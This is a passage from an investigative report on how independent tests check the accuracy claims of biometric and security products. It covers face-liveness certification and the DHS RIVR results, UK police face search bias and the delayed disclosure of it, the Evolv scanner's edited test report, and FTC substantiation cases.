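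A certificate may omit how often a product rejects genuine users. iBeta's *Incode PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes a test of a product from Incode, an American identity company. iBeta made three kinds of sophisticated fake and presented each 150 times to each of two phones. None of the 900 attacks succeeded. The letter leaves the rejection rate for genuine users to a separate report, and Paravision says many vendors never disclose this rate. iBeta often allows it to reach 15%, three times the maximum under RIVR's minimum standard.

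Three vendors have published results from both kinds of test. The RIVR figure for attacks on Incode's system is an estimate based on two vendors' statements. Incode says it had the second-lowest rate among passive systems, and Paravision says the next-best rate after its own 1.7% was eight times as high, or about 14%.

| Vendor | Attacks accepted, iBeta | Attacks accepted, RIVR | Genuine users rejected, iBeta | Genuine users rejected, RIVR |
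|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 0% at Level 2 | 1.7% | 0% | under 0.5% |
| Incode (passive) | 0% at Level 3 | about 14% | 0%, according to Incode | under 5% |
| Identy.io (active) | 0% at Levels 1 and 2 | 0% | 0% | 3.4% on Android, 6% on iPhones |

Chance cannot explain the gap between Incode's two results, because a detector that accepts 14% of attacks would almost never stop 150 in a row. One reason, according to Incode, is that iBeta tested newer software than the version in RIVR. But an earlier Incode product had also passed iBeta's testing before RIVR. iBeta's *Incode PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023) reports that it stopped all but one of 1,500 attacks.

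iBeta's Level 3 test used only sophisticated fakes, so if a simpler attack beat Incode's software in RIVR, the test may not have included it. Incode has not said which attack succeeded, so the new certificate does not show that the company has fixed the problem.

The two tests also count failures differently. RIVR publishes a system's result on the single type of attack that worked best against it. Incode points out that a system that stopped three types completely and accepted 13% of a fourth would score 13%, while a plain average would be about 3%. The counting method also changes the failure rate in Incode's 2023 test, where the one successful attack was 0.67% of the attacks with that kind of fake on that phone, 0.13% of all attacks on the phone and 0.07% of the whole test. Reporting the worst result is harsh on vendors but suits the purpose, because a criminal who finds a trick that works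 will keep using it.

By contrast, Identy.io's product was the only one of the 18 to stop every attack in RIVR, a better result than its certificates could guarantee. But *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company's press release, cites a 0% rejection rate for genuine users at iBeta, and in RIVR the product rejected 6% of those with iPhones. That is one percentage point above the 5% standard, a difference that could be chance, but a buyer should not expect a rate near zero. RIVR used hundreds of people of varied ages, so its result narrows the 0% claim to conditions like iBeta's, where cooperative subjects work with a tester.

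iBeta's website lists the products that passed, so a buyer cannot see which vendors failed or how many attempts a vendor needed. This is a larger problem than vendors funding the tests. Paravision argues that such funding creates no conflict of interest, since somebody has to pay for testing, and that is fair as far as the laboratory's honesty goes.

### Entrants under code names

Homeland Security publishes every RIVR result under a code, such as PAD-P9 for the ninth passive spoof detector, and lets vendors decide whether to reveal which code is theirs. The argument for this is that anonymity attracts companies that might otherwise stay away for fear of public embarrassment, so people can learn how bad the weaker products are. For example, the vendor whose document checker rejected 97% of genuine documents might well not have entered under its own name.

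NIST names every developer and still has results for hundreds of algorithms, which weakens the argument for anonymity, at least for face matching. Document checking is a younger field with no comparable tradition of public testing, so anonymity may be more necessary there. Even with anonymity, however, RIVTD had only 12 document checkers and RIVR had only seven.

The results show that three face-matching systems rejected more than half of genuine users, but a bank can't tell from them whether it is about to buy one of the three. Vendors with good results come forward, which makes the field look better than it is. Press releases and trade reports link seven of the 18 systems in the spoof-detection track to a vendor. Two of those seven met every minimum standard, and none of the 11 anonymous systems did.

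Vendors that go public about their tests can still choose which results to mention. Aware, a Massachusetts company, entered one active and one passive system. It announced that the active one had stopped all class A and B attacks and the passive one all class C attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. The passive system still missed the minimum standard for stopping attacks. Because it stopped every attack in class C, the most expensive class, the ones that got through must have been cheaper.

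Paravision advises customers to ask a vendor whether it entered RIVR and, if so, to get the code for every system it submitted. A large buyer can make an answer a condition of the contract. Journalists, researchers and the people whose faces the software checks have no way to require one, so if a vendor keeps its code secret, they cannot check its accuracy claims against RIVR's results.

Once a vendor reveals its code, anyone can compare its announcements with the published figures. The figures confirm some claims, including Microblink's that it was the only vendor to meet every minimum standard for documents, and Paravision's that it had the only passive spoof detector to meet every minimum standard.

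IDEMIA Public Security (2026) correctly says that it had the only active detector to meet every minimum standard. A week after publishing its press release, the company revised it to "refine language" about spoof detection, but the new version still claims "unmatched spoof resistance". The test results overturn that claim, because IDEMIA's product accepted 3.3% of attacks, while Paravision's accepted 1.7% and Identy.io's accepted none.

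The tests overturned both of Incode's claims about catching fakes. After the document track, Incode announced that its system had "successfully identified fraudulent submissions at the rates required by the program goals". Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the system accepted 13.79% of fakes, about one in seven, and missed even the minimum standard. In its article on the spoof-detection results, Incode also claimed the "lowest document fraud rate" of all the systems. The abbreviation beside that claim, DFRR, stands for document false rejection rate, the share of genuine documents that a system turns away. Incode did have the lowest DFRR, 0.6%, but that rate doesn't measure fraud detection.

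## British police face searches: a test published a year late

Developers choose whether to enter the tests run by NIST and Homeland Security. In Britain, the government commissioned a test of a face recognition algorithm that every police force was already using. In the test, the algorithm produced far more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. Police chiefs learned this in September 2024 and the public in December 2025.

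The algorithm searches the Police National Database (PND), which holds about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, for example from a security camera or a phone, and the software returns the most similar faces. A trained operator compares them with the submitted picture by eye and passes any likely match to an investigating officer. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live facial recognition, where cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. Police run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) of the test published by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

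The software is version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan ID, made by the German company Cognitec. The PND switched to it in November 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2*. Cognitec had released that version in 2020 and reached version 5.9 by the time the results came out, as Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* pointed out. The results therefore don't show how Cognitec's current product performs.

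### What officials had claimed

In October 2023 the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) called face searches a key tool for identifying suspects "more quickly and accurately". It supported the claim about speed with a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around 14 days without the software and typically minutes with it. It gave no error rate for accuracy, so a test could hardly contradict that claim. Police chiefs were similarly general when they spoke of "immense potential", as quoted by Wilding and Milmo in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*.

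The Home Office already had some reason for caution, because its own tests in 2022 found that the upgrade increased correct matches sevenfold, but also that women had more false positives than men and that performance varied between racial groups. Wilding and Boffey reported these results in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

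The department became more specific when it published the new test in December 2025. Its summary makes three claims that outsiders can compare with evidence:

- At the setting police use, the algorithm returns a match in over 99% of searches if the right person is in the database.
- At that setting, it is more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances".
- Officers always look for corroboration before acting on a match, and police are confident that their training and procedures protect the public from the bias.

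This summary, the test report, and Wilding and Boffey's article cite no claim by the developer, Cognitec, about bias in version 5.5, so there is no such claim for the test to overturn.

### How the laboratory tested the software

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, carried out the test. NPL was independent of Cognitec, but the Home Office commissioned the test and published the results.

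According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. The Metropolitan Police had collected the photographs in 2022 to test another algorithm, two years after Cognitec released version 5.5, so Cognitec could not have trained that version on them. The database contained about 180,000 London custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men.

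The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had another photograph in the database. With no threshold, the right face came first in 3,510 of them, or 99.9%. It came second in two more, and the software failed to process the remaining picture. To measure false positives, the laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database.

The volunteers' photographs were better than many that police have to work with. They were custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures and selfies, all in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. None came from a security camera. The laboratory notes that image quality varies in police searches, so the threshold may need adjusting.

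### False positives by group

The table shows how the results changed with the threshold. Apart from the first row, the figures are false positive identification rates.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| False positives, everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| White people | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
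| Asian people | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Black people | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Chance can't explain the gap between white people and the other two groups, but its size is uncertain. The standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that the rate comes from about one false match. The press correctly reported that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women in this test, but a slightly different sample could have produced a very different ratio. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

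A false positive directly harms the person in the database who becomes a possible suspect, not the unknown person in the submitted picture, and the two usually belong to the same demographic group. In the laboratory's figures, about 17% of people arrested were Black or Asian. The laboratory calculated that if the people searched for had the same ethnic mix, Black and Asian people would make up 56% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.7.

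That calculation used the laboratory's evenly balanced database, but the PND is about 100 times larger and has a different demographic mix. If the PND resembles the same arrest figures, it holds about six times as many pictures of Black women as the test database and about 84 times as many of white women. False positives would rise for both groups, but by a larger factor for white women. Under the standard model for database searches, and assuming that false matches stay within a group, the false positive rates at 0.8 would be roughly 49% for Black women and 8% for white women. These estimates are rough because the figure for white women is so uncertain, but they suggest that the real ratio is smaller than 100 and the real error rates are much higher than those in the table.

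The Home Office and the police refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they use. The "over 99%" claim suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, because the laboratory found the right person that often only in that range. At 0.8 it found significantly more false positives for women, for Black and Asian people and for people under 42. Those groups include most of the population, so "a limited set of circumstances" describes the bias poorly. The extent of the bias in ordinary use can't be tested while the threshold is secret.

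### From first findings to publication

Most of the dates come from *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by Home Office minister Jones (2026). Information about the September 2024 briefing comes from the police documents that Wilding and Boffey saw.

- March 2024: the laboratory shares initial findings of potential bias with the Home Office.
- September 2024: police chiefs learn of the bias.
- October 2024: Home Office ministers learn of it.
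- April 2025: the laboratory delivers its final report.
- October 2025: the version for publication is ready.
- 4 December 2025: the Home Office publishes it.

Jones said officials had explored the first findings with the laboratory and discussed the risks with policing experts. Draft results need checking, which may account for much of 2024, but that doesn't explain why the final report took more than seven months to appear. At 25,000 searches a month, forces ran about 350,000 searches between when ministers learned of the bias and when the public did.

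The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also learned of the bias late. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it said it had found out only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. It called this "disappointing".

The report eventually came out alongside the launch of a public consultation on police face recognition, according to a statement from the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, APCC (2025). The headline of Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* suggests that it was hard to find. The Home Office's summary contains no error rates for any ethnic group, so readers had to open the full report to see them.

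### The higher threshold and its reversal

The published report did not mention that police had briefly reduced the bias and then let it return. After the September 2024 briefing, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads" and got the order reversed the following month.

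Wilding and Boffey learned this from council documents "seen by" their two outlets. They don't explain how they got the documents, so the case can't be credited to freedom of information law, unlike the release of a test report on the Evolv weapons scanner.

According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the effects of bias by race, age and sex, but it also had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". The Home Office defended the system, saying that its priority was to protect the public and that trained officers carefully reviewed every result. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches by November 2025, according to the documents, although nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

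Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told the reporters that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that false matches also waste police time. In January 2026, two months after the period the documents cover, retrospective face recognition contributed to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

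Whether the higher threshold was a mistake depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, which the reported documents don't show. In the laboratory's test with clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost only about 8% of correct matches, whereas police lost three quarters of their possible matches. If most of those were false, the higher threshold did little harm. If many were correct, the software must give much lower scores to the pictures police submit than to the laboratory's, and a 99% success rate on clear photographs is a poor guide to real searches. Both could be partly true. The forces could have found out by checking a sample of the lost matches against the outcomes of the investigations.

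A higher threshold also raises a fairness problem. At 0.9 the software produced no false positives, but it found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. If police used it at that threshold to identify victims, it would be most likely to miss those who were Black.

### A better result for Corsight

The laboratory reached a more favourable conclusion about Apollo 4, a live face recognition algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight. Essex Police had paused its use of live face recognition after finding potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Biometric Update's *National Physical Laboratory* page reports that evaluations of Corsight's software followed.

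The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used recordings of the same 401 volunteers, who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff nearly 4,000 times, among ordinary crowds, in the summer of 2022. The laboratory ran the recordings through Apollo 4 with a watchlist of 180,000 faces and then estimated the false alert rates for smaller watchlists. Apollo 4's thresholds use a different scale from Cognitec's.

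| Threshold | Right person found | Estimated false alerts, watchlist of 18,000 | Significant group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | Yes, in false alerts |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | No |
| 63 | 83% | fewer than 1 in 20,000 | No |

Some forces have used 55. At 50, the estimated rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, above the limit of 1 in 1,000 that national police guidance suggests. The laboratory therefore judged the algorithm not equitable at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000, but equitable with one of 1,800.

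The result at 55 is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds. Even with the full watchlist, the laboratory recorded only seven false alerts there, involving an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. It acknowledged that this was too few to reveal a difference between groups. Having so few false alerts is good, but it doesn't show that they are spread evenly.

The two algorithms' results are also much more alike when their overall false positive rates are similar. At a threshold of 40, Apollo 4 had an overall false positive rate of 2.9%, close to Cognitec's 2.7% at a threshold of 0.8. Apollo 4's rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women, compared with Cognitec's 9.9% and 0.1%. The comparison is inexact because one test used video and the other used still photographs, but it suggests that Apollo 4 got the better verdict largely because the laboratory judged it at stricter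 settings.

Corsight AI (2026) announced that the test confirmed "consistent results across diverse real-world use cases". The laboratory tested only one use, on five sunny days, and the share of people recognised at a threshold of 55 ranged from 84% to 93% between days. The company's claim of equitable performance is limited to strict thresholds or small watchlists. Police officials also reported the results selectively. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* lists all three thresholds but gives the findings only for 55 and 63.

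### The replacement and the inspection

The Home Office's main answer to the bias is a new algorithm from the French vendor IDEMIA for a new national matching service. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's IDEMIA test makes a narrower claim, that "there are settings" that combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups.

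That condition matters because Cognitec's algorithm also had settings without significant group differences in false positives, and police abandoned a stricter setting after a month. The Home Office says police may change the new service's settings "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again complain about too few leads, they could loosen those settings and bring the bias back.

The department expected to have the new algorithm in operation in 2026. But in November, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services still reported that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The inspectorate counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face comparison vendor CaraComp. That is far above the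 14% under the stricter threshold, although searches may have been counted differently for the two figures.

The Home Office had asked for the inspection in response to the laboratory's findings. The inspectors examined how officers use the search results, which the laboratory had not done. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding that some investigators didn't know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. These findings overturn the Home Office's claim that officers always seek corroboration, though they don't show how often officers failed to do so. Ben Russell, the police lead on face recognition, responded that forces remained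 committed to using the technology responsibly.

A week before the inspectors reported, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog. The inspectors also wanted clearer legislation, but some of the problems they found were more basic, such as officers submitting blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. The laboratory's 99% figure came from clear photographs and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one. The Home Office's summary mentions neither condition, so this report rates its accuracy claim as narrowed.

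## The Evolv weapons scanner and the report released on request

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, makes a walk-through weapons scanner called Express for stadiums, schools and hospitals. In March 2022 a university centre published a test report that gave Express 2.84 out of 3. A longer version, which the centre kept private, showed the scanner had missed 42% of large knives. The public learned this through a freedom of information request and an office mistake.

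Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. Evolv says its AI compares these with the "signatures" of known weapons, so visitors can keep phones and keys in their pockets. Chief executive Peter George said the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. Evolv also advertised "weapons-free zones". A subscription cost about ten times as much as ordinary metal detectors, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Evolv Technology* (2023).

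### Two versions of one test

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanner in October 2021 at a soccer stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Security practitioners scored each of the scanner's functions from 0 to 3. There were two reports on the test, one public and one private. 10TV's *Columbus City Schools to spend $3 million to install weapons detectors* gives their lengths, and IPVM, the security trade publication that obtained the private report, describes what the public one left out.

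| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 pages | 52 pages |
| Knives | no separate score | 1.3 out of 3 |
| Micro-compact pistols | no separate result | 92% detected |
| Evaluators' comments on knives | none | detection "unreliable"; customers should see the data |

The public version concealed the knife result by averaging eight assessments of the scanner's response to ferrous (iron-containing) metals into one score of 2.7. If all eight counted equally, the seven other than the knife assessment must have averaged about 2.9. The overall score diluted the knife result further because it gave the same weight to minor features, such as a red icon that warns of a lost connection, for which Express got full marks.

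### What 24 walkthroughs can show

The testers carried large knives through the scanner 24 times, and it missed them ten times, a miss rate of 42%. The standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58/24), or about 10 percentage points, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. IPVM reports that Express detected 53% of knives, but these counts give 58%. No whole number of detections out of 24 gives 53%, so IPVM's figure must come from a different count or from an average of the rates for separate knives.

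The formula understates the uncertainty because it treats every walkthrough as an independent trial. Express never detected some of the knives, and carrying the same knife through again adds little information. The miss rate therefore depends heavily on which knives the testers chose, so a school can't use it to predict how many of its students' knives would get through.

But even a small test can disprove a claim to detect everything, because one knife that the scanner never detects is enough. If the trials were independent, a scanner that missed only 10% of large knives would miss ten or more out of 24 in about one in 20,000 tests. The testers had also set Express to its second-highest sensitivity, according to Conor Healy, IPVM's government director. The scanner would probably miss more at lower settings.

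The test is weaker evidence about guns. Express detected many types every time, but even with no misses in 24 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as about 12%. It missed a micro-compact pistol twice and had a detection rate of 92%, which implies about 25 attempts and a true miss rate of perhaps 2% to 26%. An evaluator noted that Express had detected every such pistol before the testers added unspecified "additional rigors", so its detection rate in the harder trials was below 92%.

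George's claim about knives covered only "large tactical" ones, and Healy concedes that this gives Evolv some leeway. IPVM's pictures of the test include knives whose blades look shorter than five inches. The claim about "all the bombs" has no such qualification. One evaluator wrote in the first draft that Evolv was "unable to detect any non-ferrous metals", such as aluminium and lead. IPVM points out that such a scanner would miss a lead pipe bomb or plastic explosives, and says Evolv pushed NCS4 to delete the comment.

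### Evolv's part in the test

Evolv described NCS4 as a "trusted, fully independent third party". The documents behind IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* include a draft agreement that names Evolv as the test's sponsor. Two people familiar with the costs said the test's price was about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, at a listed price of $10,000 each. Neither Evolv nor NCS4 disclosed the payments when the report came out. Evolv later told The Capitol Forum that every company pays for these tests.

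Payment alone need not distort a test, as with the laboratory certificates for spoof detectors. But Evolv also helped to write the criteria and the report, as the emails show:

- July 2021: NCS4 sends Evolv a template for the scoring criteria. Evolv fills it in and delivers the last version the day before the test.
- December 2021: an Evolv executive reads the first draft of the report and replies that "the results appear lower than expected".
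- January 2022: Evolv lists scores that it considers too low. In tracked changes, an employee deletes the 1.3 for knives and the conclusion that they "were not consistently detected". Five days later, Evolv returns separate public and private drafts.
- February 2022: Evolv changes a warning that umbrellas and other harmless items "will produce false alerts" to "may".
- March 2022: the day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asks NCS4 to delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm. NCS4 keeps it.

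NCS4 replied that it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. It said it had not altered the ratings that Evolv thought were low. It did remove one of them, a 2.0 for a feature related to sensitivity settings, saying that the evaluators had not observed the feature adequately. The original draft listed ratings from all three evaluators.

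NCS4 also said its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". Evolv had advertised this one as "third party validation".

Evolv said it had never requested changes to the scores, which seems inconsistent with its marketing chief's email. It didn't dispute the private report's conclusions. Its main defence was that publishing them would give attackers "a blueprint" for getting past security. An Evolv advisory board that included former heads of the Secret Service and the Transportation Security Administration repeated this argument in 2024.

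The argument is somewhat persuasive for details such as which knives get through, and the BBC withheld those too. It is much weaker for the overall miss rate, because knowing that rate wouldn't help an attacker choose what to carry. It also doesn't justify publishing a flattering average without the warning about knives. Evolv offered customers the private version under a non-disclosure agreement. However, the school district in Columbus, where the test took place, confirmed that it had not received a copy before it acquired its scanners, WCNC Charlotte reported.

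Evolv was too involved in this test for it to count as independent in the sense used here. But its involvement makes the knife result more convincing, because Express did badly on criteria that Evolv had drafted.

### The mistaken release

The BBC wrote that IPVM had obtained the private report through a freedom of information request, which is true but incomplete. Healy told The Capitol Forum that IPVM had asked for the full report and for all correspondence between Evolv and NCS4. The university refused to release the report, but when it sent the correspondence, it accidentally included documents it had meant to withhold.

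WCNC Charlotte and NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* also describe the release as a mistake. Consistent with this account, the university later refused NBC Chicago's repeated requests for the report, although IPVM had already made it public.

The records law therefore entitled IPVM to correspondence, but IPVM got the test results by luck. Healy did not say whether the drafts showing Evolv's deletions were among the documents sent by accident, so a more careful release might not have revealed the knife score. IPVM later needed the American Civil Liberties Union to defend it against legal threats over its reporting.

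IPVM could make the request only because NCS4 belongs to a public university, which has to answer requests under state law. Private laboratories generally have no such duty. In February 2024 Evolv announced that a British government security agency was among the testers that had found Express "highly effective". Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that the BBC found the agency does not do this kind of testing. Evolv then said that a private company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the scanner. Metrix confirmed that it had run tests but denied validating anything. A journalist who wants those results depends on Evolv or Metrix to release them. Similarly, a journalist can use a public records request to get a private AI laboratory's files only if a public body holds copies.

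Public bodies can also refuse to release a test report. Records laws commonly exempt trade secrets, confidential business information and security details, and a vendor can plausibly claim that a test report contains all three. The exemption can cover a whole document. The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *Winston-Salem State University*, a notice about a cybersecurity audit of a public university, discloses that the auditors found reportable problems and withholds everything else.

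If an agency redacts parts of a document before releasing it, the rest may mislead readers in the same way as NCS4's public report. IPVM received the email containing Evolv's final test criteria, but almost all of it was redacted.

Appealing a refused records request takes time. In an unrelated case, the University of Southern Mississippi refused to give a newspaper documents about a $112,500 settlement. The newspaper appealed to the state's Ethics Commission, which put off its decision, according to PogoWasRight. A requester also has to know that a document exists. IPVM knew because NCS4's public report mentioned a confidential version.

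### Scanners in use

IPVM published the private results in autumn 2022, about a year after the test. The school board in Utica, New York, had already bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools in March 2022, the month of NCS4's public report, according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. On 31 October a student walked through one with a knife and stabbed another student. The district, which had already spent roughly $4 million, paid another $250,000 to replace the scanners in its high schools. In the schools that kept them, staff found three knives on students without help from the scanners, The Intercept (2023) reported. The stabbed student has sued Evolv, which broadly denies the allegations, according to ABC News.

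Raising the scanner's sensitivity helps it detect knives but also produces more false alarms. When Utica tried a higher setting after the stabbing, the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US advertising law. At six New York venues, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) and IPVM saw Evolv's Express scanner wrongly flag one visitor in four (S.T.O.P., 2024).

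Public-records requests to customers can produce much larger samples. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman report figures that the Dorchester County school district in Maryland released after such a request. Evolv Express raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans (23%) over seven months. Staff confirmed a weapon in 123 cases, or about one alert in 270.

In a 2024 pilot in the New York subway, police made nearly 3,000 searches with Evolv scanners. They found 12 knives and no guns. The scanners gave 118 false alerts, about 4% of searches. Passengers may carry fewer laptops and binders than students do, or the police may have set the scanners to a lower sensitivity, so the lower rate doesn't show that the scanner had improved.

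The absence of guns is also weak evidence of how well the scanner works. If one passenger in 10,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would probably find none in 3,000 searches. Records from everyday use also don't show how many weapons a scanner missed, since nobody knows what people who didn't set off the alarm were carrying. Measuring that requires a test with known weapons, like the one in Columbus.

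### The Federal Trade Commission's order

On 26 November 2024, after a 5–0 vote, the FTC filed a complaint against Evolv and a settlement. It alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. A second count concerned the NCS4 report (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The FTC alleged that Evolv had called the test independent without disclosing that the company had helped design it and had worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings.

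A federal magistrate judge signed the order on 5 December. Its text is attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results only if they are not misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Advertising lawyers call the duty to have such evidence "substantiation", and the FTC has also enforced it against other AI companies.

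The order allows Evolv to make claims about these subjects if it can support them, although NBC Chicago's summary lists them as if Evolv could no longer mention them. The order doesn't require Evolv to commission a new test or publish its evidence. It lets the FTC demand the company's records, but doesn't give that right to schools considering a purchase.

The order also let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. Evolv said the affected contracts made up about 4% of its annual recurring revenue. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but argued that the FTC had no authority to create a right to cancel. Ferguson thought the remedy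 was lawful but "on the very edge".

Evolv paid no fine and neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The company said the case concerned old marketing and that the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products.

Many customers stayed with Evolv. Cera and Koppelman spoke to a school safety director who had asked police officers to carry "every weapon imaginable" through the scanners and was satisfied with the results. A sister fund of Cera and Koppelman's publisher owned Evolv shares. Evolv gained 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

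In June 2026 Evolv's bag scanner, eXpedite, received a designation under the SAFETY Act, a federal law on anti-terrorism technology, which Evolv Express already had (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express*, 2026). George cited the Express designation to investors in 2022 as "further validation" of Evolv's technology, but Healy says a designation limits a company's liability after an attack and does not mean the government has approved the product.

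Evolv says it has improved its software since the Columbus test. In 2023 it added a more sensitive setting, but warned that Express would still miss some knives. Customers can try the scanners, but as of October 2023 Evolv had not let IPVM test them, and IPVM could not buy one elsewhere. Outsiders cannot test the current detection rate without a customer's cooperation. The old claim to recognise all guns, bombs and large tactical knives is overturned, most clearly for bombs, because Express could not detect the materials in some of them.

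## Two advertising cases: IntelliVision and Workado

The knife results in the Evolv case came out by accident, but in two other FTC cases over AI products, the damaging figures were already on public websites. IntelliVision, a California company, told customers that its face recognition software was among the most accurate on the market and had no racial or gender bias. Workado, an Arizona company, advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that neither company had tests to support its claims.

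### The substantiation rule

The FTC can challenge an advertisement as false, which requires evidence about the product. It can also challenge an advertisement because the seller lacked adequate evidence when it ran, whether or not the claim is true. The FTC explained this duty of substantiation in a 1984 policy statement. An objective claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, and buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. Making the claim without a reasonable basis is therefore deceptive in itself.

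How much evidence a seller needs depends on the advertisement. A company that writes "tests prove" must have those tests. If the advertisement mentions no evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts think is reasonable. A figure as precise as 98.3% arguably implies that somebody measured it on the kind of material customers will use.

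In practice, the rule shifts the burden of proof to the seller. An outsider who doubts an accuracy figure normally has to get the product, run a large enough test and defend the choice of data. The FTC can instead ask the company for its evidence. It still has to show that the evidence was missing or inadequate, but it doesn't need to run its own test, so it can act even on claims that outsiders can't check.

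A seller can't undo a violation by testing the claim afterwards, but the FTC says that bringing a case is often inappropriate if later evidence proves the claim true.

In its 1984 statement, the FTC also ended a practice that would have helped to show how often claims fail. It used to send the same demand for evidence to many companies in an industry at once. It decided that these rounds cost too much and achieved little, and switched to private requests to individual companies. If a company produces good evidence, the public may therefore never learn of the request.

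### IntelliVision and the NIST rankings

IntelliVision sold its software to equipment manufacturers and other businesses. Its parent company, Nice North America, built it into home security systems that residents could unlock with their faces. The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision challenged four main claims.

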